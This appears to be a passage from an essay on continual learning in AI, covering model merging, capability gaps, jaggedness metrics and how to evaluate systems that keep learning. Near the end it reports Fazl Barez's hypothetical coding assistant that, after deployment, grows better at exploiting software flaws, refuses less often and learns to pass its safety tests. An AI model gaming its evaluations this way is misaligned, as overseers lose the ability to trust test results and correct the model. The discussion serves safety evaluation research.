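Each score is an average over the six fields. The best form of weight averaging recovered 42.3%, and plain distillation recovered 30.0%. On business tasks that require tools, the distilled student did worse than the original model. A method from *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) that combines weight averaging with distillation recovered 79.8%.

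Liang and colleagues raised this to 97.0%. They started from the average of all the models' weights and trained mainly on questions that a specialist got right and the original model got wrong. They also gave every field equal weight and used a frozen copy of the starting model as an extra teacher to preserve its existing knowledge. Dropping either the equal weighting or the extra teacher reduced recovery by about 30 percentage points.

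The equal weighting matters because fields with long answers otherwise dominate the training. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Open-MOPD* when they taught one student from specialists in mathematics, coding and following instructions. Instruction tasks made up 20.3% of the questions but, because their answers are short, only 0.99% of the tokens the student learned from. The student fell furthest behind on those tasks. Rebalancing the fields, along with other changes, raised overall recovery from 35.6% to 83.4%. A careless merge could therefore add unevenness by favouring jobs that produce long documents over jobs that need a one-line reply.

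Even a nearly perfect merge may not make a model less uneven. The standard deviation of scores across Liang and colleagues' six fields was 6.2 points for the original model, 6.5 for the set of specialists and 6.1 for the final student. The specialist in perception, the weakest field, improved on the original by only 2.3 points, while the specialist in business understanding, the strongest field, improved by 4.4. Merging can pass on only what the specialists learned, and they did not improve most where the original model was weakest.

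A merged model can beat the specialists it learned from. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), one model outperformed the matching specialist on all four tasks and averaged 58.77, about 14 points above the specialists. But it also learned from automatic checks of its own answers, which many jobs don't provide.

### Lessons that stay with one copy

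Some customers will not share what their copies learn outside their own organisation. Liang and colleagues trained their student model on questions from each specialist's own training, which for a law firm would mean using its clients' contracts. Averaging needs only the copies' weights, so it allows merging under privacy constraints, as Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. But weights can also reveal facts, so a copy trained on contracts might answer questions about them, just as Shenfeld and colleagues' model answered questions about recent disasters.

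Firms also have commercial reasons to keep lessons to themselves. Sutskever expects many AI companies to specialise, because each will have spent heavily to become very good at one thing, such as litigation, and its rivals won't want to repeat the work. Patel objected that a single company could have a copy learn every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that it wouldn't happen.

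Lessons can also contradict each other. If one magazine never opens with a question and another always does, a merged model can't satisfy both unless it knows which one it is writing for. Gao and colleagues found that disagreement between teachers was probably not the main cause of their losses, but their specialists taught different subjects, whereas the two magazines would be giving opposite instructions for the same task. A rule like this is better kept in a note or a separate add-on for each customer, while the central model learns only what the jobs have in common.

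Each additional copy also contributes less. Wang and colleagues built 10,866 merged models from specialists in nine fields of mathematics, science and coding. The average error in predicting text followed this curve:

L = L∞ + A/(k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists, L∞ is the error that the curve approaches as k grows, and A and b are constants, with b small. If b is zero, five specialists remove 80% of the error that merging can remove, and nine remove 89%. These figures don't show that five copies could learn every job, because the curve describes average error over broad subjects, and a custom that only one firm follows would hardly affect that average. Averaging a thousand copies equally would also shrink each copy's changes to a thousandth of their size.

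### A fine-tuned specialist for every field

One of Patel's critics thinks he overlooks a simpler route, fine-tuning in layers. A legal AI company could adapt a leading model to law, then to the law of each country, and large firms could adapt it further to their own departments. The critic thinks this is rare only because general models improve so fast that it is hardly worth the trouble. Fine-tuning need not be expensive, as Transformer reports that small add-ons to a model can each take no more memory than a short phone video, and that Google already lets customers train them.

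O'Neill and Partridge partly agree. They consider continual learning "essentially solved" for a fixed task such as summarising documents, because a company can keep collecting examples and retraining. They don't think this would produce an AI employee, because nobody can list an employee's tasks in advance, and an employee may hear an instruction once and have to follow it from then on.

They also argue that specialists are easier to keep updating, since a model that knows only insurance claims has few other abilities that an update could damage. Lampinen's evidence counts against this, because larger and more broadly trained networks tend to forget less.

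Fine-tuned specialists could make the set's abilities more even without any model learning on the job, but only in fields where enough customers would pay for a specialist. The critic concedes that the cost would be harder to justify for a podcaster than for a major firm. It would be even harder to justify for the biologist's slides.

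## Closing a gap versus covering it

A firm that pays for a fine-tuned specialist model will probably judge it by whether the old mistakes stop. But the firm's records would look the same whether the model had gained the ability it lacked or someone had dealt with only the particular cases where the firm noticed the mistakes.

### What each outcome means

A gap is closed when the new ability meets three conditions:

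- It persists without the aid that produced it, such as a note, a worked example or a teacher.
- It carries over to reworded versions of the task and to adjacent tasks that need the same skill.
- It survives whatever the system learns next.

A gap is covered when the system succeeds on the cases it has encountered so far but fails on cases that differ in ways that would hardly trouble a person who had the skill. For example, an agent might learn to process a client's invoices in euros but fail on an invoice in Swiss francs.

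Many repairs fall between closing a gap and covering it. An agent might handle francs, dollars and yen, but only while a file of instructions is in its context window. A tester therefore has to check each condition separately, and also has to say whether "the system" means the model, which uses the file as an aid, or the agent, which includes the file.

### A zero for long-term memory

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, argue that workarounds already hide some of AI's most serious gaps. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. To measure this, they adapt ten broad abilities from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests for people, and give each a maximum of 10 points:

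| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are old, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on their scores that November. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would do better, especially on memory, but would not reach 100. The visual score would surely be higher now, given GPT-6.2 Astra's results on elementary vision tasks.

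The score of zero for storing memories comes from strict tests. In one, a user tells the model always to use the Oxford comma, and the tester checks whether it still does so without a reminder after a week's worth of other experience. In another, the model has to recall the plot of a 3,000-word story after 48 hours' worth of experience. Recall must happen in a new session, with external tools switched off.

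Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that make up for weaknesses elsewhere. A long context window lets a model use its working memory in place of long-term storage. Internet search makes up for unreliable recall and hides the lack of a memory for private, changing experience. They warn that these workarounds create a "brittle illusion of general capability". Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, add that long context gives a false impression of long-term memory and is impractical over weeks or months. Khoja, who helped write the definition, thinks that memory storage needs a breakthrough but that ordinary engineering can probably fix the other nine abilities.

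The practical objection to long context is sound, since six months of one agent's work would fill the memory of dozens of chips. It is less clear that every workaround hides a missing ability. Even in 2025, ChatGPT could save a preference about commas if a user asked, and the test rules don't specify whether such a feature is an external tool. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't state whether performing when prompted is enough.

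GPT-5 also got full marks for recognising letters within words, and *SubTokenTest* suggests that it does this kind of task by spelling words out at length. This is a workaround too, but the model can use it on any word without outside help. A workaround can therefore close a gap if it works on new cases and is always available to the model.

### Four repairs

Suppose an agent's notes include the line "count letters with code". It can then count any letter in any word, including words it has never seen. It fails if its harness can't run code, or if the word is in a photograph and the model misreads it before the program starts. The note doesn't help much with syllables, because English spelling doesn't reliably show how many a word has. The agent already knew how to write the program, so the note only reminds it to do so. A newer model that spells words out unprompted would lose little if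 someone deleted the note.

Another agent handles a client's invoices and has memorised fourteen exceptions, such as that the Lyon office wants its invoices in French. It may apply these more consistently than a person would, but it will probably get a fifteenth wrong, and it will keep applying an old one after the client drops it. Moving the list from a file into the weights would not change this. An experienced account manager might have noticed that each office follows its own country's rules, and could then guess what a new office will want. If the exceptions are arbitrary, though, nobody could guess the next one, and there is nothing to learn beyond a complete, current list.

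A fine-tuned model needs no aid when it answers, so it meets the first condition. Suppose a developer trains a model on 40 requests that it got wrong last month. These are invented results, each out of 40:

| Requests | Before training | After training | After next month's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's failures | 0 | 38 | 29 |
| The same requests, reworded | 2 | 33 | 24 |
| Adjacent requests | 11 | 13 | 12 |

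The developer could conclude from the first two rows that the model has learned the skill. But it has hardly improved on adjacent requests, and the next round of training erases part of what it gained. Rewording alone is too easy a test. Calderon and colleagues found that models could handle rephrased questions but not reversed ones. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend also testing on similar but distinct questions, to catch models trained on the test.

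People rely on aids too, and this doesn't prove that they lack the ability. A pilot reads a checklist before take-off but could do most of the steps from memory, and would know what to do if an instrument gave a strange reading. A passenger with the same checklist and clearly labelled switches might get through the steps if nothing went wrong, but wouldn't know what to do if a warning light came on. An examiner could tell the two apart only by taking the checklist away or changing the conditions.

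### Harnesses that fit some games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games of that name, describes a harness that covers a gap without closing it. The harness scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves, but it cannot play any other game.

The benchmark's developers also hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness could work on games its builders had not seen, but its success on one did not predict whether it would work on another.

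An agent that revises its own harness can have the same problem. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), using 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands. The agent worked through the tasks, saw which attempts passed, and rewrote its prompts, tools and memory over five rounds. Across three models, the rewritten harness raised the average success rate on a single attempt only from 67.6% to 69.7%, on the same tasks the agent had used to improve it. Making five attempts at each task with the original harness and keeping any that passed gave 82.0%. The gains from rewriting also carried over only weakly to new tasks.

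Wang and colleagues found better results in long games. The agent scored 80% higher when it revised its harness for a particular ARC-AGI-3 game than when it spent the same effort refining its play with a fixed harness. This adaptation is useful, but each revision was for one game, so the comparison does not show that the agent got better at games in general.

*Continual-ARC* includes examples of both. GLM-5.3 Flash's saved programs helped with familiar rules but hardly at all with unseen puzzles, so they did little more than cover the gap. Training Qwen3.5-9B's weights helped with both, even without the stronger model that had taught it. Training therefore closed part of the gap, at least for similar puzzles, but the experiment didn't test whether the improvement would survive later training.

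### The case for judging the whole system

If an agent always has its notes and the ability to run code, and it always counts letters correctly, then for its user it can count letters. Accountants, similarly, are expected to use spreadsheets. One reader of Todd's essay pointed out that human ability varies greatly with the tools allowed, from pencil and paper to mathematical software. Notes even have advantages over weights, because a user can read them, correct them and give them to the next model.

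*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind, takes this view. It judges a system by what it can accomplish, regardless of how. It recommends testing a system together with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their products work and the parts may be impossible to separate. A test of the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the product performs in use. The human brain has specialised parts too, and people are tested with all of them in place.

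OpenAI makes a similar argument about the two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI uses both settings in its products, so the lower score reflected conditions that few customers would choose.

Even Hendrycks and colleagues allow that long-term memory might be a separate module, such as a small set of added weights that keeps changing with experience. If that would count as real memory, a well-maintained set of files probably could too.

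The whole-system view has problems too, some of which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges. The view implies that a model becomes more intelligent when someone builds it a better harness, which is like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. And if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. The paper suggests giving human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

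The system also has to exist. Some people argue that models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and need only the right software around them. Todd replies that building that software is a large part of the challenge, and that some of the gaps look like missing skills. One system's work also shouldn't be credited to another. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

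ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games in a workspace where the model could run code. In a maze game, the model first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict how patrols would move. It checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such tools. But a system that can build a new tool when the task changes is much closer to having the ability than one that depends on a finished tool from its developers.

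The whole-system view is persuasive about the first condition, since an ability that depends on notes or tools is real as long as the system always has them. But the other two conditions still apply. An agent that has memorised fourteen exceptions fails on the fifteenth, whether a tester examines the model or the whole product. Calling a system reliable is a prediction about future cases, and success on past cases isn't enough to support it.

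### When the difference matters

If a job never changes, it may not matter whether a gap is closed or only covered. An agent that processes the same three forms for years can do so well with a covered gap.

Most jobs change, and a covered gap reappears in unfamiliar cases. These may differ from familiar ones in ways people barely notice. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, and the models of the time did much worse on the larger versions.

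The aid can also disappear. A company might switch off an agent's memory for privacy reasons, or move to a product that can't run code. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its own notes. Sometimes the aid still exists but doesn't reach the model, as when GLM's harness in *Continual-ARC* stored the right rule but usually failed to display it. When a harness fails to load a note, the agent may have no sign that the note ever existed.

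Users can also be misled by success. Suppose an agent has processed 300 of a client's invoices without a mistake. If its true error rate were p, the probability of such a record would be:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

An agent with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance of handling 300 invoices without a mistake, so after 300 successes the firm can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, provided that future invoices resemble past ones. Then the client opens offices in new countries, and 10% of its invoices involve exceptions that the agent has never handled. If the agent gets all of those wrong, its error rate rises to about 10%, and the firm could not have predicted this from the 300 successes.

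People are especially likely to make this mistake because, as Mitchell observed, one skill often predicts similar skills in humans. A manager would expect an employee who had handled fourteen exceptions to recognise a fifteenth, or at least to ask about it. If the agent does neither, a covered gap can do more harm than an obvious one, because a firm that knows its agent can't handle an invoice will give that invoice to a person. A capability profile based only on familiar cases would show the covered gap as a strength and make the agent look more even than it is.

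## Measuring the abilities of a system that keeps changing

A tester can expose hidden gaps in a system's abilities by including unfamiliar cases in a test. But if the system keeps learning afterwards, the results apply only to the version that was tested.

### One model, several scores

Every customer of a frozen model uses the version the developer tested, so a careful test before release stays valid. If a system learns, its responses depend partly on what it has kept from earlier work, so two copies with different histories can respond differently to the same request.

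Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how large the difference can be in *Experience Rot*. In one puzzle, a task list ranks priorities from 1 to 4, but its documentation doesn't explain whether 1 or 4 is the highest. On this and three similar puzzles, agents with no experience of the service succeeded 63% of the time. Agents that had completed one task under the current rules always succeeded, but the success rate was 23% if the service had silently changed its rules since that task. The same six models produced all three figures, so no single score describes how well they use the service.

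The order of the tasks may also affect scores. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on the same 50 tasks in two different orders. One agent, Clin, had the highest average score in one order and the lowest in the other, though with three runs per order, some of that difference could be due to chance.

Whether memory appears to help a model can also depend on when the model is tested. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) let four models manage their own memories. All four at first did better than they had without memory, then peaked and declined, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up doing worse than it had without memory.

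Copies that start out identical can therefore become different. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers transplanted memories between agents that had talked to one another. Across twenty pairs, the transplant moved an agent's personality test results about 60% of the way toward those of the agent the memories came from. Copies might diverge less in skill than in personality.

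### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

To find out whether such changes make a system more or less even, a tester needs a measure of unevenness. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose one that compares a model with people. They first convert the model's score on each task to a common scale:

z′ = (x − μ) / σ, with any result above C or below −C cut to that limit

- x is the model's score on the task.
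- μ is the average human score, and σ is the standard deviation of human scores.
- C is a limit, such as 3, that stops one extreme score from dominating the result.

A z′ of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. The z′ values for all the tasks form the jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is the jaggedness index, J:

J = √[ Σ (z′_i − z̄′)² / N ]

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the average of the z′ values. J is zero if the model is equally far above or below people at everything. Morris and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two tasks:

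| | Contest mathematics (z′) | Visual puzzles (z′) | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks but gained more on its weaker one, so J fell by about 0.6. Morris and colleagues designed this comparison for successive versions of a model, but a tester could also apply it to one system before and after a month of work.

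The profile shows which tasks a user should not give the model, the average shows how strong the model is overall, and J shows how much its standing relative to people varies from task to task. Morris and colleagues also consider the model's floor, the level it reaches in all its abilities, because they think a rising floor makes dangerous new strengths more likely.

### Tasks, scale and the people compared

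The index can change even if the model doesn't, because it depends on which people the model is compared with. In the Gemini example, the mathematics scores are relative to people who took a selective contest, while the puzzle scores are relative to ordinary people. Most ordinary adults would score close to zero in the contest, so both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics if they were compared with ordinary adults. J would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

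The choice of scale can determine whether a model seems to become more or less even. Suppose people average 50 on one task, with a standard deviation of 25, and 90 on another, with a standard deviation of 5. A model scores 75 on the first and 80 on the second, so its z′ values are 1 and −2, and J is 1.5. After practicing the second task, it scores 90 on it. The gap between its raw scores has grown from 5 points to 15, so by that measure it has become less even. But J has fallen to 0.5, so it has become more even compared with people. Both answers are valid, but someone who wants to know whether the model will surprise its users should probably prefer the human comparison.

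Limits on the scores can hide growing strengths. A model with uncut values of 4 and 0 has a J of 1.5 after the cut at 3. If it improves to 7 and 1, J falls to 1, although the uncut gap has widened from 4 to 6. An easy test has the same effect. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 in the mathematics contest, so it had almost no room to improve there, and any gain on the puzzles would make it look more even.

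J also depends on how many tasks of each kind are in the test. Suppose a model has a z′ of 2 on every text task and −1 on every picture task. J is 1.5 for a test with five tasks of each kind, but only 0.9 for a test with nine text tasks and one picture task. A tester who adds or drops tasks between two dates could therefore create a trend in J even if the model had not changed.

### Five abilities after a month at work

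Suppose the trade magazine puts one copy of an agent on news items and fact-checking for a month. Another copy spends the month laying out pages and counting the items in product photographs. These are invented scores out of 100:

| Ability | At release | After a month on news | After a month on pages and photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing news items | 80 | 92 | 80 |
| Checking facts | 70 | 86 | 70 |
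| Spreadsheets | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Page layout | 50 | 50 | 68 |
| Counting objects | 40 | 37 | 52 |
| Mean | 60 | 65 | 66 |
| Standard deviation | 14.1 | 21.0 | 9.5 |
| Lowest score | 40 | 37 | 52 |

After a month, the two copies have almost the same mean. The news copy's mean has risen, but it has also become much more uneven, because it improved at what it already did well and got slightly worse at counting. The other copy practised two weak skills and became more even.

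A tester should report the mean, the spread and the lowest score. The mean alone would hide the difference between the copies, and a system could reduce its spread by getting worse at its best skills. The lowest score shows how badly the system can fail a user, but it depends on a single ability, so chance can easily distort it. The system's weakest ability may also be one that nobody has tested. Kelly and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to measure the upper limits of models' abilities, and few check whether models are reliable on simple tasks.

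*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses averages that give extra weight to weak scores. One is the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For the news copy, it rises from 56.5 to 58.0, a gain of 1.5 points rather than 5. This summarizes the copy's gain more fairly, but a single number can still hide a loss in a weak skill if strong skills improve enough.

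A measure of the profile's shape would almost completely miss the problem. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes correlating a system's scores before and after a disturbance to check that its strengths and weaknesses keep their relative positions. The correlation for the news copy is 0.98, which looks very stable, because the copy is still strong and weak at the same skills. The correlation for the copy that became more even is only 0.87.

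### Following the whole path

Testing a system on only two dates can miss changes between them. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that testers should study a system's trajectory, which is the record of how its behavioural profile changes over time as it learns. This profile covers both what the system can do and what it tends to do, such as refusing harmful requests.

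They list unbalanced specialisation as one failure, in which a system becomes proficient in one field at the expense of others. They warn that this would make the system more jagged and so harder to use reliably. They also list the opposite case, in which practising one skill improves an unrelated one. That would support premise 5, but it could also give a system a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for.

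Ideally, someone would test every copy after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues think this is infeasible if each user's copy changes often, so they propose trial runs before release and forecasts afterwards.

In the trial runs, many copies work through long simulated histories. A tester can write the tasks, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, the tester pauses the learning and measures each copy's profile. The runs might show, for instance, that one in twenty copies loses the ability to count after six months working on contracts. A forecasting program would then train on these records. Given the current state and upcoming tasks of a copy already at work, the program would predict how that copy's profile will change and estimate how uncertain the prediction is.

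The paper is a proposal without experiments, and it describes two obstacles that might defeat the plan. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow quickly, as they do in the weather. Two copies with nearly identical histories could then end up with very different abilities, and nobody could forecast either copy's abilities for long. Finding one such pair would show that this can happen, but testing could not rule it out, however many pairs stayed similar.

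The other obstacle is that a system's early experience may decide which of several stable patterns of behaviour it settles into. For example, an agent that fails at a spreadsheet might make a note to avoid spreadsheets, and so never get the practice that would prove the note wrong. If no trial run included that early failure, the tester would never see this pattern. An attacker could look for such patterns.

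*Experience Rot* gives some reason for concern, because a single earlier task changed the outcome. But the effect was easy to predict once the researchers knew what that task was, so it isn't evidence of chaos. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers choose learning methods in which small differences shrink over time, and pause or reverse the learning when forecasts stop working.

Fazl Barez, one of the paper's co-authors, had given a similar warning for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Barez imagines a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Users with legitimate requests object to its refusals, so it refuses less often. Testing it constantly might not help, because it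 could also learn from the tests and get better at passing them.

Barez suggests requiring a new evaluation whenever a system drifts too far from the version that passed. The limit on drift would have to apply to each ability separately. The magazine's news copy, for example, lost 3 points at counting while its average rose by 5.

In the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan makes the same point about alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend. Many current evaluation and alignment methods assume a single base model that doesn't change.

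Some evaluations may go out of date quickly even if the system does not learn. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about its reliability was as large as the biggest change they had seen from a software update. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden jumps. They attribute the drift in reliability to unrecorded configuration changes, suppliers' updates and changes in who was being interviewed. An agent that also learned might therefore need testing more often.

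### An experiment with learning on and off

A direct test of whether learning on the job evens out a model's abilities could work like this:

1. Start with identical copies of one model in the same harness. Let most of them learn as they work, and keep one copy that retains nothing.
2. Choose about twenty abilities before the work begins and write 50 test tasks for each. Include known weaknesses, such as counting objects, and abilities that none of the jobs will use.
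3. Give the learning copies four different jobs. Arrange the work for each job in two different orders, and run each order three times.
4. Test every ability at the start, then after a day, a week, a month and six months. Each time, duplicate the copy, switch off the duplicate's learning, test it and delete it, so that the working copy learns nothing from the test.

This makes 24 learning copies. They share one starting test, so the experiment needs about 101,000 attempts at test tasks, including those by the copy that doesn't learn.

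The main result would be the difference between learning and not learning on the same date:

effect on unevenness = J (learning on) − J (learning off)

The comparison copy serves the same purpose as the memoryless copy in Asawa and colleagues' measure of gain. It also controls for outside changes, because a supplier may update a model without changing its name.

Chance alone makes any model look uneven. If a model had exactly a 50% chance of passing every task, and we tested twenty abilities with 50 tasks each, its scores would still have a standard deviation of about 7 points. This error affects both sides of the comparison, so much of it should cancel out, but a small change in J would still mean little.

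Repeated runs are necessary for the same reason. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the software that plans a self-driving car's movements, repeats the training with a different random starting point to separate the effect of order from chance. It also counts the cases that get worse after an update, which an average can hide.

Where people have to grade the work, the same people should grade every copy without knowing which ones learned. Two reviewers in Zhang and Esposito's study differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches of interviews, more than the 0.53 by which the agent improved over five months. When the stricter reviewer joined, the improvement almost disappeared from the raw scores.

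The tester should also record what each copy learned, because a score may rise for reasons other than learning. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tested an agent that converts databases from one system to another. Its score rose from 0.141 to 0.155 over seven rounds of experience, but part of the rise came when the agent switched to a different strategy for the whole test. After six rounds, it still had no verified experience in its memory.

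### What would count as evening out

The tester would sort the tasks into those the copy practised, adjacent tasks that need the same skills, and abilities the job never used. The likely results would then look like this:

| Outcome | Practised tasks | Adjacent tasks | Unpractised abilities | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening out | Improve, especially where weak | Improve | Hold steady or improve | Falls |
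| Covering | Improve | Hardly change | Hardly change | Falls only if the test uses practised tasks |
| New unevenness | Improve | May improve | Hold steady or get worse | Rises |

The gains would count as evening out only if they also met the conditions for a closed gap, which means lasting without special help and surviving later learning. The mean score should not fall either. New unevenness could come from growing strengths or from damage to unused skills, and scores on unpractised abilities would show which.

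The choice of jobs could decide the result in advance, as it did for the magazine's two copies, so the experiment needs both work that the model does badly and work that it does well. If unevenness falls only when the copies practise their weaknesses, learning can even out a model's abilities, but only if someone assigns the work for that purpose. The evidence for premise 5 would be much stronger if weak abilities improved even in copies that had never practised them.

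### The nearest published studies

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have run this whole experiment, though several have run parts of it.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* comes close to measuring how a model's abilities change as it learns. It tested the model on all three tasks before training and throughout it. But it kept the tasks in a fixed order, and because the model practised all three, the results can't show what happened to its other abilities.

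*PATH-Bench* did vary the history. After a short warm-up on helpful tasks, Yang and colleagues gave each of eight agents a long series of other tasks and repeatedly retested it on one coding problem. When most of the intervening tasks were the kind that interferes with that problem, all eight agents ended up doing worse on it than they had after the warm-up. Even when most of the tasks were helpful, five of the eight got worse. The study also included a version without memory, but the study covered only coding and tool use, with one underlying model.

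Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, had agents write and revise instructions for themselves, then tested those instructions on new tasks of the same type. Of 21 sets of instructions that helped on the practice tasks, 5 kept all of the gain, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. One agent had a rule to create a summary file when a task required it, and changed the rule to create one every time. These results are useful evidence of covering, but none of the new tasks required a different ability.

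*Use and Disuse* (2026) moved agents from simulated household chores to simulated science experiments and compared them with agents that started with empty memories. Several kinds of memory helped, by widely varying amounts. A capability profile would require testing the agents on many more kinds of work.

Tests for damage have been similarly narrow. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents got worse at earlier tasks whether they changed their workflow, skills, weights or memory, but it did not test a broad range of abilities the agents had not practised. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) ran two general tests on a model after training it to remember personal details. The model's mathematics score fell from 92.3 to 90.8, and its score on academic subjects rose from 68.5 to 70.3.

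Joshi and colleagues tested a wider range of earlier abilities, but their models learned from prepared sets of examples. A working agent would have to learn from whatever came up on the job.
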